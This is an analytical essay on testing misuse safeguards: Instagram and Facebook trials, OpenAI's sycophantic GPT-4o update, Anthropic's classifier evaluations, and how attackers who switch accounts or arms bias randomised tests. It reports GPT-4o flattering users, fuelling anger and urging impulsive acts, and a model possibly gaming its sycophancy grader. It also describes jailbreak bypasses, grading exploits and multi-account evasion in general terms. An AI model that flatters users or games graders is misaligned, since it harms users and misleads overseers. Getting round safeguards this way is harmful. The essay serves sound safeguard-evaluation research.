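A blocked follow never reaches its target, but a follow that Instagram removes a day later has already notified the target, who may have followed back. Removing the customer's follow does not remove the return follow, which is what customers of Boostgram and the franchises were paying for. These services also offered automatic unfollowing, so that customers could keep their new followers without following anyone themselves. Instagram's delayed removal may have had the same effect for some customers.

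Hublaagram's customers lost the follows they had requested, but the service listed prices only for likes and for an exemption from taking part in the exchange, so it earned no fees directly from follows. DeKoven and colleagues write that customers lost out under delayed removal, but they don't report how many followers the customers lost. The services may have carried on because they did not notice the safeguard or because it did them little harm, and the trial cannot show which.

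### From 10% of accounts to 90%

The researchers worried that a safeguard on 10% of accounts might be too narrow for the services to notice, especially if its effect was delayed. Boostgram had about 3,000 paying accounts, so each safeguard would have reached roughly 300 of them, which together paid about $30,000 a month in fees. A company could easily blame those customers' complaints on faulty software.

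They therefore ran a second, broad stage for two weeks. The control bin stayed the same, and the other nine bins received delayed removal at first and blocking from day 6. The services reacted much as before. Boostgram ignored delayed removal, even though it now affected nearly all of its customers, but cut its follows to the threshold once blocking began.

This is fairly good evidence that the first reaction to blocking did not depend on the treatment share. The evidence on delayed removal is weaker, because that part of the broad stage lasted less than a week. Hublaagram had taken three weeks to react to blocked likes, which are much easier to notice than follows that vanish a day later. A long trial at 90% could therefore have produced a reaction that six weeks at 10% and a few days at 90% did not.

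Instagram then left the broad safeguards running for several more months, blocking likes and removing follows a day after they were made. All the services eventually moved their likes to other networks, where the blocking did not apply, and one of them used a large collection of proxies, intermediate computers that disguise where traffic comes from. The two franchises eventually moved their follows back to the original network, where delayed removal still applied, so they had either not noticed the removals or found them tolerable.

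A developer who made a decision at the end of the broad stage would not have known about the services' move to other networks. By then, blocking had run for six weeks at 10% and about one week at 90%, and the services had responded by staying near the threshold. The delay makes economic sense because a service needs almost no new equipment to lower the number of follows per account, but it has to pay for new networks and proxies. It has little reason to do so while 90% of its customers are unaffected.

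Comparing the bins might not have revealed the move even if the service had moved earlier. A service that moves all its likes to a new network does so for customers in the control bin too, so likes above the threshold on the old network would fall to zero in both bins and the difference between them would disappear. To detect the move, Instagram had to recognise the service's traffic on networks where the safeguard did not apply.

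Each bin contained a tenth of Instagram's accounts, so chance differences between the bins were probably small. But only three companies were deciding how to adapt. They behaved alike when Instagram blocked follows and differently when it blocked likes, and it is hard to predict from three cases what a fourth company would do.

It is also unclear which safeguard harmed the services more. After a few months, Hublaagram listed everything it sold as "out of stock" and stopped taking payments, which DeKoven and colleagues attribute to its inability to keep producing unblocked actions. Hublaagram had the highest revenue of the three, and Instagram was blocking the likes it sold. Blocking provoked more adaptation than delayed removal but may also have harmed the business more, though there was no untreated Hublaagram for comparison. Instazood later also gave up its automation service and became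 a blog about social media marketing, according to *1001 Followers in 20 Days*, but the reason is unknown.

A few weeks after the researchers presented their results, Instagram (2018) announced that it would remove fake likes, follows and comments from accounts that used such services. Removal in the trial had been silent, but this time Instagram would message the account holders about it and ask them to change their password, according to CBS News' *Instagram cracking down on fake likes comments follows*. Customers would learn from the message that Instagram had detected the service, and changing the password would lock the service out of the account. The lack of reaction to silent removal in 2017 is therefore poor evidence of how services would react to the version that Instagram announced.

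### Facebook's safeguards, one after another

A year before the Instagram trial, Facebook had tried a series of safeguards against collusion networks without a control group. *Measuring and mitigating OAuth access token abuse by collusion networks* (Farooqi, Zaffar and colleagues, 2020) describes how members gave these networks access tokens, digital keys that let an app act on a user's behalf. The networks used the tokens to make members' accounts like one another's posts. The researchers used 22 decoy accounts to identify about a million participating accounts.

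From August to October 2016, the decoys kept requesting likes while Facebook introduced one safeguard after another. The researchers judged each safeguard mainly by how average likes per post changed afterwards. They published detailed results for two networks, official-liker.net and hublaa.me.

| Starting day | Safeguard | official-liker.net | hublaa.me |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Cut the activity allowed per token by more than 90% | Fell from over 400 likes to under 200, then began to recover after about a week | No effect |
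| 23 | Cancelled a random half of the known tokens | Fell from 350 to 275, then gradually recovered | Fell from 320 to 250, then gradually recovered |
| 28 | Cancelled all known tokens, then half of the newly found ones each day | Fell sharply and settled at about 100 | Fell sharply, then began to recover |
| 36 | Cancelled all newly found tokens each day | Stayed between 110 and 192 | Fell steadily; the site closed on day 45 and returned on day 51, with likes down to 120 |
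| 46 | Limited likes per internet address | Stopped | Got round the limit with over 6,000 addresses |
| 70 | Blocked two hosting networks | | Stopped |

Facebook used randomisation on day 23 only to choose which tokens to cancel. Comparing the two halves would have been misleading because a cancelled token produces no likes. The safeguard would have looked perfect even though the networks were collecting fresh tokens from new and returning members and their deliveries were recovering. Farooqi and colleagues instead measured what the decoys received, which captured the networks' whole response, including the replacement of lost tokens.

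This method often can't separate one cause from another. When hublaa.me closed on day 45, Facebook had been cancelling all newly found tokens for nine days, but the site might have closed for some other reason. The effect of the address limits is also hard to isolate. Farooqi and colleagues say that the limits began on day 46 and that other popular networks stopped working on day 63, but on day 55 Facebook had also started using software that looks for groups of accounts acting in step. The researchers credit the address limits and report no major effect from the software, because the networks rotated their accounts and spread out their likes. The address limits are a plausible cause, since many networks used only a few addresses, but the dates alone don't establish it. A control arm would have helped, provided that the networks could not shift their activity into it.

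The final block on hublaa.me's two hosting networks is easier to interpret, because all of the site's likes stopped. Farooqi and colleagues report that Facebook's safeguards had remained effective for more than six months, but warned that collusion networks might later evade them by using proxies or hijacked computers. On Instagram, where the safeguard also depended on recognising particular networks, one of the services started using proxies within months.

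## How do AI developers test safeguards on live traffic?

AI developers have published nothing as informative as the Instagram trial. OpenAI and Anthropic both describe how they check changes before and after releasing them to everyone. Neither appears to have published a trial that gave a misuse safeguard to a random share of users and counted the harm in each group, though they may have run such trials privately. The closest published result is a pair of percentages from OpenAI on how much less GPT-5 flatters people. Otherwise, the evidence comes mostly from running classifiers without letting them block anyone, paying people to attack them, and measuring how often the classifiers interrupt users.

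### The flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI runs randomised tests, but one that it has described in some detail missed a serious problem. The test was of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which was meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent information. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that its responses were geared to pleasing people even when this was bad for them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update wasn't a safeguard, but a similar test of a safeguard could also miss a serious problem.

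In offline evaluations, OpenAI scored the updated model on fixed datasets covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Experienced staff also talked to the model at length, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm done by malicious users. OpenAI also tracked hallucination and deception, mainly to follow progress rather than to block launches. Finally, it ran an A/B test on a small number of users and compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between side-by-side answers, and usage.

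The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no evaluation in the launch process measured it. OpenAI therefore had only the testers' vague objection to weigh against the good results, and it launched the model.

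The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began returning everyone to the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

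Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the randomisation failed. The A/B test probably measured correctly whether users would prefer the new model in the short run. But a randomised test only compares the arms on what the team measures, and the team did not measure sycophancy.

Sycophancy is much more common than serious misuse, so OpenAI could have measured it with far fewer users. If 5% of the old model's replies and 7% of the new model's were sycophantic, OpenAI would have needed to grade about 2,200 replies in each arm, each from a different user, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The rare harm in the earlier example required 471,000 accounts per arm. OpenAI could have asked the uneasy testers what bothered them, turned their answers into grading instructions and applied them to replies from both arms.

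The A/B test was also partly circular, because it measured success with the same kind of user thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings behind the new reward signal that the update had added to training. We should expect a model trained to earn approval to earn more of it, whether or not its answers are better. Judging a classifier by its own flags has a similar problem. OpenAI believes the new signal helped weaken the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

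OpenAI's first explanation was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may help if people tire of flattery, but it won't help with those who continue to enjoy a model that encourages their bad decisions.

In its fuller account, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process, improve its A/B tests and treat behavioural problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B results look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, announce even subtle updates and sometimes add an "alpha" phase for users who want to try a model early. Because alpha testers choose to take part, their ratings can't stand in for those of ordinary users, though their complaints can reveal what to measure. The commitment to block launches over behavioural problems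 matters most, because in April OpenAI launched even though at least some testers had noticed that something was off.

### What OpenAI has measured since

By August 2025, OpenAI was measuring sycophancy in A/B tests. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports early tests comparing gpt-5-main, the fast version of GPT-5, with the latest GPT-4o. In a random sample of replies, gpt-5-main was sycophantic 69% less often with free users and 75% less often with paying users. The offline results were similar, with a sycophancy score of 0.052 for gpt-5-main and 0.145 for GPT-4o, a 64% reduction.

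This kind of evidence was missing in April, and it is encouraging that the live and offline results roughly agree. But OpenAI gives no sample sizes or margins of error, and calls the live result preliminary. It also reports only relative changes, so a 75% fall could mean that the share of sycophantic replies went from 8% to 2%, or from 0.8% to 0.2%.

The test also compared two whole models, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the training against sycophancy. That matters to someone hoping to use the same training on another model, though not to someone deciding which model to deploy. During that training, OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward. If the same grader also produced the A/B figures, GPT-5 may partly have learned to write replies that score well with the grader, much as GPT-4o learned to write replies that earned a thumbs-up. OpenAI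 doesn't say whether it used a different grader for the A/B test.

OpenAI has also reported live measurements of how its models handle conversations about mental health, with weaker results. It found that the Instant version of GPT-5.1 did slightly better than the previous version on live traffic, with low statistical confidence, and slightly worse in offline tests. OpenAI calls the live result an "online measurement", which could mean an A/B test or a comparison of one period with another.

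Both results may be correct. OpenAI says its offline tests use difficult, near-worst-case conversations, typically very long ones in which an earlier model has already behaved badly. A model could improve in most conversations but get worse in these. If the harm is concentrated in them, an average over live traffic will hide it.

Conversations that suggest psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking are hard to measure even in a large live test. OpenAI says they are so rare that small differences in how it measures them can greatly change the reported numbers. If 5 conversations in 10,000 are real cases and a grader wrongly flags another 5, the reported rate is twice the true one. A 40% fall in real cases would then appear as a 20% fall, because the number of false flags would stay the same.

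OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update on 3 October 2025 had larger effects, reducing the replies that fell short of OpenAI's desired behaviour in such conversations by 65–80%. That figure covers only what the model wrote. To learn whether users were better off, OpenAI would have to follow people in both arms after the conversation ended, which is much harder and raises privacy problems.

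### Running a classifier without letting it block

Anthropic has published more about misuse, mostly about its Constitutional Classifiers. These models are trained to recognise dangerous requests and answers, using examples that another model generates from written rules. Anthropic tested the newest version in shadow deployment.

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. A probe, which is a classifier that uses very little compute, scored each exchange from the model's internal activations while the model was writing. If the score passed a threshold, a second classifier, a language model trained for the task, also scored the exchange. The system then combined the two scores, giving the probe's a weight of 55%, and flagged the exchange if the result was high enough.

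The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%, so only about one in 110 of the escalated exchanges ended in a flag. The share escalated matters because the second classifier uses far more computing power than the probe. That share depends on what real users ask, which developers can only guess in a laboratory test. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the system needs about a fortieth of the computing power of an earlier design in which a language model checked every exchange.

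Because nearly all traffic is harmless, the false alarm rate can't be much above the flag rate of 0.05%, or five in 10,000, even if every flag was a mistake. Some of the flagged exchanges were presumably real attempts at misuse, and reviewers could read a sample to estimate how many. The flag rate doesn't measure how many harmful exchanges the system missed, and a classifier that missed all of them by flagging nothing would have a flag rate of zero.

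An average over all traffic can also hide a large effect on a few people. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that, with the first version of the classifiers, the increase in refusals was more noticeable for chemistry questions. A chemistry teacher could find such a system unusable even if the average user noticed no change.

### Was the new system really seven times better?

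Anthropic compares the 0.05% with 0.38% for the first version. The two figures measure rather different things, so the comparison is weak evidence that the new system bothers users less than a seventh as often.

Sharma and colleagues measured the 0.38-percentage-point rise in the refusal rate on 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai. They ran the classifiers on saved conversations, an approach similar to deployment simulation, in which a new model writes new replies to old conversations. The rise amounts to about 19 conversations, so its margin of error from chance alone is about 0.17 points either way. The first version's other well-known figure, a 23.7% increase in the cost of running the model, is an estimate from token prices that assumes an efficient implementation.

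Also, the classifiers behind the 0.38 figure covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same methods to rules that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false positive rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%. The newer system covers all four types of weapon, so by this comparison the improvement could be much more than sevenfold. But Cunningham and colleagues also built their own version of the older design, which refused only 0.073% of production queries, and the newer system's 0.05% is about a third lower.

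| System | Computing cost, older design = 100 | Production queries refused or flagged | Attempts by red-teamers | Serious weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 150 | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| Two language-model classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
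| Probe followed by a language-model classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

In these results from Cunningham and colleagues, the new system, in the last row, flags slightly more queries than the two designs before it. Its clearest advantage is that it needs less compute. This also helps safety, since a developer can run a low-compute classifier on all of its traffic.

### What happens when the classifier starts blocking

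Because shadow deployment blocks nobody, its flag rate can be a poor guide to what happens after launch. Suppose 100 people each send one request for help with a nerve agent and the classifier flags all of them. If the classifier then goes live and each person makes five more attempts after being blocked, it may record 600 flags, and a team could mistake the increase for new attackers. If half of them instead find a wording that gets past the classifier on the second attempt, there will be fewer flags even though 50 people got what they wanted. Legitimate users can also respond to blocks by rewording their questions or moving to a competitor.

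Anthropic has relied on red-teaming to see how people respond to being blocked. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 of them were active. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a technique that works on nearly every question in a field. The red-teamers tried to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions, and they could usually resubmit once after learning which answers had passed. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, none of them got all ten answered in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

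However, the prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, too much for it to be deployed. Sharma and colleagues tested the usable version, with the 0.38-point rise, only on automated attacks, and it blocked over 95% of them. The first paper's best-known evidence of robustness and its figure for the burden on users therefore come from two different systems. Cunningham and colleagues improved on this by testing a single system both in shadow deployment and with red-teamers.

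Red-teamers adapt, and some eventually succeed. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge in which 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions but only four answered all eight. Those four needed an estimated 50 hours on average, and at least 33. These figures help a developer judge how much skill and patience an attack requires. To predict how much harm remains after deployment, the developer would also need to know how many real attackers have that skill and patience.

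Red-teamers also have different goals from attackers. In Sharma and colleagues' trial, the most successful reports mainly exploited the grading, for instance with very long answers that collected points for technical detail without being especially dangerous. Someone trying to make a weapon gains nothing by fooling a grader, and might keep a successful jailbreak secret instead of reporting it for a reward.

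The differences in robustness between the systems in the table are also less certain than they look. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a serious weakness if it gets more than five of eight questions answered in at least half as much detail as an unprotected model would give. Red-teamers found one such weakness in the new system in 198,000 attempts, compared with the 3.7 expected at the older design's rate. If the two systems were equally hard to break, a result at least this favourable to the new one would occur about 15% of the time. Attempts by the same person are also far from independent, which weakens the evidence further. In addition, the systems protected different models, and Anthropic changed the rewards and questions along the way. Randomly assigning red-teamers to systems within a single programme would give a cleaner comparison fairly cheaply.

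Anthropic has also tested how well it can respond to new attacks. The safeguards report describes a set of about 16,000 red-teaming prompts, which Anthropic split in half by date. It generated variations on the earlier attacks, retrained the classifier on them and tested it on the later half. Splitting by date prevented the classifier from training on the attacks used to test it. The success rate of the later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%, but retraining also raised false positives on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. The people who wrote the later prompts had never faced the retrained classifier, so the result shows only that it recognises attacks similar to those it has already seen. Anthropic says in the report that it expects jailbreakers to develop new techniques.

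### The safeguards on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic repeatedly changed the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 in 2026. It released the model on 9 June with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (using one model's answers to train another). When a classifier fires, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

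The Hacker News (2026) reports that in an internal evaluation before the launch, the classifiers stopped the model from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks, though the testers did not try to evade them. In another test before the launch, an outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of the partner's harmful single-message requests.

Within three days of the launch, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards. It placed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor. The technique got the model to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one, but several weaker models could do the same. Anthropic still trained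 a new classifier to block the technique, and restored access on 1 July after the government lifted the controls.

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Like the test on 30 public jailbreaks, this measures protection against a known attack. Anthropic also says the classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, but doesn't say how much more often. Its account of the relaunch describes no randomised comparison between the old and new classifiers.

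Anthropic accepted these false alarms deliberately. It sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk ones such as developing exploits, low-risk ones such as scanning public systems, and benign ones such as debugging. The classifiers are meant to block the first two categories, but they also block many low-risk requests and some benign ones because Anthropic sets the threshold to leave a "safety margin", which it made larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A wider margin should let fewer dangerous requests through, and a trial would need to measure how many fewer and how much the margin hinders other users.

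The figures Anthropic has published since then mostly concern the burden on users. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier reduced biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85% in testing. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally fires on harmful and dual-use research, but gives no rate of missed cases. Fallbacks would also drop if the classifier missed more harmful requests, so without that rate readers can't tell how much protection, if any, Anthropic gave up.

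In September 2026, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that users of its coding tool could expect around 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards. It also describes this as 60% fewer false positives, but Anthropic had changed its rules to let the model look for software vulnerabilities. Suppose 30 of every 100 earlier interventions had blocked that kind of work. Allowing it would remove those 30 even if the classifier became no better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones. A trial could separate the two effects by including a third arm that combined the old classifier with the new rules.

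Anthropic also hid a safeguard from users when it launched Fable 5 with an invisible restriction on using the model to develop frontier language models. After complaints, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make the restriction visible. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), it said that visible safeguards have to be robust because people can probe them, while an invisible one can be narrower and cause very few false positives. Instagram's experience supports the point about probing, since the automation services reacted to blocked follows but not to silent removal. But Instagram hid its safeguard mainly from companies that broke its rules, while Anthropic hid one from all of its customers, including those it flagged by mistake.

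Anthropic staged at least one change. To make distillation harder, Fable 5.1 doesn't let new API accounts keep the record of the model's earlier reasoning if they edit its side of a conversation. Accounts created before the launch on 1 September can still do both until later models arrive. Anthropic staged the change to avoid disrupting existing customers, so older and newer accounts differ in more than the safeguard. Comparing accounts opened just before and just after the launch would be fairer, although the launch may have attracted different customers. But Anthropic says distillers often use thousands of fake accounts, and any distiller who opened some before the launch can keep using the old method from those.

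## What goes wrong when attackers can move between arms?

An attacker who is blocked in a randomised trial doesn't need a new technique, just as a distiller with old accounts on Anthropic's service doesn't. Trying again may be enough, because the next attempt can be assigned to the control arm. This displacement biases the comparison between the arms even if no attacker learns anything during the trial.

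### Five tries at one answer

Suppose an actor wants one piece of prohibited help and will try up to five times. The developer assigns each request to an arm at random. The control arm answers every request it receives. The new safeguard has an 80% chance of blocking each request it screens, regardless of what happened on earlier tries.

Compared request by request, the safeguard looks excellent, because only 20% of treated requests succeed, compared with 100% in the control arm. But the harm depends on how many actors eventually get an answer. With a treatment share of 10%, the safeguard blocks any given try with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. An actor fails only if this happens five times in a row:

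0.08⁵ ≈ 0.000003

That is about three actors in a million. At full rollout, the probability of failing is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

| Treatment share | Fall in success rate, treated vs control requests | Actors who never get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 0.0003% |
| 50% | 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 80% | 19% |
| 100% | no control arm | 33% |

Displacement makes the comparison between arms too favourable to the safeguard. Without the safeguard, 10,000 such actors would make 10,000 successful requests, about 1,000 of them in the tenth of traffic that becomes the treatment arm. During the trial, they make about 10,870 requests. Of these, 1,087 go to the treatment arm, where 217 succeed, and 9,783 go to the control arm, where all succeed. The treatment arm therefore has 783 fewer successes than it would have had without the safeguard, and the control arm has 783 more.

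A developer who looked only at the total would make the opposite mistake and conclude that the safeguard is useless, because there were 10,000 successes both before and during the trial. Repeated tries hide the benefit of full coverage, since an actor who keeps trying needs only one unprotected request. About two fifths of the benefit comes from extending the safeguard to the last 10% of traffic.

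Neither arm shows what happens when actors move to another provider. At a 10% share they have little reason to leave, since almost all of them still get their answer. At full rollout a third of them fail, and some will try a competitor or a model run on their own computer. If half of those who fail succeed elsewhere, the number of actors who get help falls by only 16%, although the developer's records show a fall of 33%. A developer may reasonably decide that it is responsible only for its own service, but then it shouldn't present the 33% as a reduction in harm to the world.

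### Assigning actors instead of requests

If the trial assigns whole actors to arms, it correctly measures the safeguard's effect on the developer's own service. All five of an actor's tries then land in the same arm, so 33% of treated actors fail and no control actors do. This difference equals the effect of a full rollout, whatever share of actors is treated.

The developer can usually assign only accounts to arms, not the actors who use them. Suppose an actor has two accounts and makes up to three tries from one and then, if necessary, two from the other. If 10% of accounts are in the treatment arm, both of the actor's accounts are in it only 1% of the time. In the other 99% of cases, the actor can always get an answer from a control account.

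| How the actor divides the five tries | Fall in successes per account, treatment vs control | Actors stopped during the trial | Actors stopped at full rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| One account | 33% | 3.3% | 33% |
| Two accounts | 52% | 0.33% | 33% |
| Five accounts, one try each | 80% | 0.0003% | 33% |

When actors have more accounts, the safeguard looks more effective but stops fewer of them during the trial. A measured fall of 52% could mean that the safeguard will stop 52% of actors, if each has one account, or 33%, if each has two.

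The 33% figure also assumes that tries are independent, which is doubtful for a classifier. A classifier that blocks a question about nerve agents may well block every rewording of it. If the safeguard always blocks the same 80% of actors, full rollout will stop 80% of actors instead of 33%. Yet a trial that assigned 10% of requests to the safeguard would show a fall of 82%, almost the same as before. The developer would have to follow each person's successive tries to tell the two cases apart.

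So far, the actors have landed in each arm by chance. But some may notice that one account gets more answers than another and seek out the arm with the weaker safeguard, which would increase the displacement.

Online advertising has a similar problem without any attackers. *Experimenting in Equilibrium* (2019) notes that experiments on advertising auctions suffer from interference because the same advertiser may appear in several auctions. Li and Tang (2022), in *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, study software that bids for advertisers and adjusts its bids according to its overall results. If a trial changes the rules in some auctions, the software also changes its bids in the others. Li and Tang conclude that this commonly biases A/B tests. Like the actor who wants one answer, the software can meet its goal with results from either arm.

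### A small trial produces different data

Many systems learn from the traffic they handle, and a system that handles 10% of traffic sees different data from one that handles all of it. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, describe this problem for software that recommends content. They define the bias at a treatment share ρ as

bias(ρ) = τ_exp(ρ) − τ*

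where τ_exp(ρ) is the difference between the arms at that share and τ* is the full-rollout effect, measured after users, creators and the software have adjusted. In a small trial, most of the data still come from people using the old version. The control arm therefore runs in nearly its normal conditions, while the new version runs in conditions that the old one created. Zheng and Zhao expect the bias usually to favour the old version.

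Zheng and Zhao give two examples. In one, a redesign of the thumbnail images in a content feed had no significant effect on either of two groups of users in tests before launch, but analyses after launch showed an improvement in both. Creators may have changed their images to suit the new format, and the software may have promoted the items that benefited. In the other, changes to a ranking algorithm produced small gains before launch and consistently larger ones afterwards. Zheng and Zhao don't report effect sizes or explain how they ruled out other changes after launch, so these cases are only suggestive.

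When a misuse classifier is retrained on the requests it blocks, its training data can grow by a larger factor than the treatment share. In the five-tries example with 10,000 actors, the safeguard blocks about 870 requests at a 10% share and 26,900 at full rollout, which is 31 times as many for a tenfold increase in share. At full rollout, blocked actors no longer have an easy alternative, so they keep trying.

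The effect of a rule that suspends an actor after three blocked requests would depend even more on the rollout share. At full rollout, 51% of actors reach three blocks, so the rule would raise the proportion stopped from 33% to 51%, assuming the developer can suspend all of an actor's accounts. A small trial would show almost none of this benefit, because with 10% of requests randomly assigned to the safeguard, only about one actor in 2,000 reaches three blocks.

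Displacement therefore makes the safeguard look better than it is, while a shortage of data can make it look worse. The two biases may partly cancel, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel exactly.

Zheng and Zhao suggest training each version only on data from its own arm and giving the arms equal traffic. This makes the comparison fairer, but they warn that it can be too expensive at scale. Each version would still learn from only half the data it would have at full rollout.

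### Testing whether the arms interfere

During a staged rollout, a developer can watch the average over both arms and also compare the effect measured at each stage as the share of people receiving the new version changes. Without interference, the effect should stay the same apart from noise. Zheng and Zhao recommend including a stage in which half of people receive the new version, and checking whether the effect grows as that share rises.

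In the five-tries example, the success rate is 80% lower for treated requests than for control requests at every treated share, so a developer who compared only these rates would find no sign of interference. The developer would see it in the number of successes in the control arm, scaled up to the whole service. For 10,000 actors, this number would stay at 10,000 without interference, but it rises from 10,870 at a 10% treated share to about 16,500 at 50% and 28,800 at 90%.

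A real attack campaign could also raise this number between stages. Running different shares at the same time in separate parts of the service avoids that problem, as long as actors don't move between them.

A different test runs two kinds of randomisation side by side. Saveski, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Network Effects*, tried it on LinkedIn, where a change to one user's feed can affect what that user's connections see. They divided users into densely connected clusters. In some clusters, chosen at random, they assigned users to treatment or control individually. They assigned other clusters as a whole, so everyone in a cluster received the same version. If users don't affect one another, the two methods should give the same estimate on average, so a large difference suggests interference.

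The first trial ran for two weeks on 20% of LinkedIn's users and showed no significant difference between the estimates. The second ran for four weeks on 36% of users. The initial analysis again showed no significant difference, but after subtracting each user's earlier activity, Saveski and colleagues got a p-value of 0.048.

The method is sound, but that result isn't convincing evidence that LinkedIn's users affected one another. It only just meets the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the published numbers don't seem to produce it. For the adjusted analysis, the paper lists a difference of 0.33 between the two estimates and a standard deviation of 0.57, which would give a p-value of about 0.57. Saveski and colleagues multiplied their figures by a constant to conceal the raw data, but that would not change the p-value.

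Comparing clusters is also much less precise than comparing individual users. In the first trial, each method covered 10% of users, but the cluster estimate's standard deviation was nearly nine times as large before any adjustment. Clusters also contain only part of the interference. When the researchers divided LinkedIn into 10,000 clusters, only 21% of connections fell within a cluster. Their companion paper, *Testing for arbitrary interference on experimentation platforms* (2017), shows that neither estimate is unbiased when interference is present. A difference between the two estimates can therefore reveal interference, but it doesn't give the full-rollout effect.

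Facebook has used the approach more widely. *Network experimentation at scale* (Karrer, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that runs both kinds of trial together by default, and reports two cases with significant network effects. Saveski and colleagues used only clusters of nearly equal size, but Karrer, Shi and colleagues find that, with a suitable statistical adjustment, unequal clusters can capture interference better without losing accuracy. This finding is useful for misuse trials because one actor may have two accounts and another two thousand.

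A developer could run the same test by treating accounts that appear to belong to one actor as a cluster. In the example with five accounts per actor, assigning accounts separately would show a fall of 80%, while assigning linked accounts together would show a fall of 33%. That gap would be easy to detect in a large enough trial.

Unlike LinkedIn's users, actors who evade bans have a reason to conceal their connections. If the developer fails to link any of the five accounts, both methods will show 80% and the test will find no interference. The reliability of such a result therefore depends on how well the developer can link accounts, and it is lowest for the actors who are best at hiding.

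### Extra police patrols in Bogotá

Displacement is easier to measure on city streets, where researchers can count crimes in places that the police did not target. *Place-based interventions at scale*, a working paper by Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019), describes a 2016 trial in Bogotá in which police increased patrols on randomly chosen high-crime streets. The trial covered 1,919 street segments, each running from one intersection to the next. For eight months, 756 of them received 77 minutes of patrol a day on top of the usual 92. The city also assigned 201 segments to receive better lighting or rubbish collection, and 75 segments were assigned to both programmes.

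The police hired nobody for this. Instead, patrols spent about a minute less on each of the other segments in their area, too little to make much difference there.

Of the 1,163 control segments, which received no extra patrols, 705 lay within 250 metres of a treated segment, so crime displaced a short distance would often have moved into the control group. Before the trial, the researchers planned to divide the controls into those within 250 metres of a treated segment, those between 250 and 500 metres away, and those farther off. Comparing near controls with distant ones estimates displacement, and comparing treated segments with distant controls estimates the direct effect. The two outer bands did not differ significantly, so the researchers combined them. They also counted crimes on tens of thousands of nearby segments outside the trial.

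Reported crime fell by about 13% on segments with extra patrols, which could easily have been chance. Nearby segments gained an average of only 0.017 crimes each over the eight months, but there were about 52,000 of them. Across both programmes, Blattman and colleagues estimate 101 fewer crimes on treated segments and 914 more nearby. The estimated net increase is 813 crimes, about 2% of the city's reported crime, with a 95% interval from a fall of 914 to a rise of 1,926.

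Displacement alone can't explain those central estimates, since moving 101 crimes adds only 101 elsewhere. Much of the increase seems more likely to be due to chance, though offenders may have committed more crimes on less profitable streets. The trial provides better evidence on how large the benefit could have been, and in the version published in 2021, Blattman and colleagues say they can rule out a total reduction in crime of more than 2%.

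Displacement is also easy to overlook when it spreads over a large untreated group. In the five-tries example, the 783 displaced successes equal 78% of what the treatment arm would have had without the safeguard, but they raise the control arm's total by only 9%. When harm is rare, an increase of that size could easily be mistaken for chance variation.

A simple comparison can overstate displacement. Segments in Bogotá's dense centre were near a treated segment in almost every possible random assignment, and they may also have had more crime for other reasons, which the comparison would count as displacement. To correct for this, Blattman and colleagues simulated the assignment many times to find each segment's chance of being near a treated one, then used those chances to weight the data. An analysis that left out this weighting and ignored the clustering would have greatly exaggerated both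 the displacement and its statistical significance.

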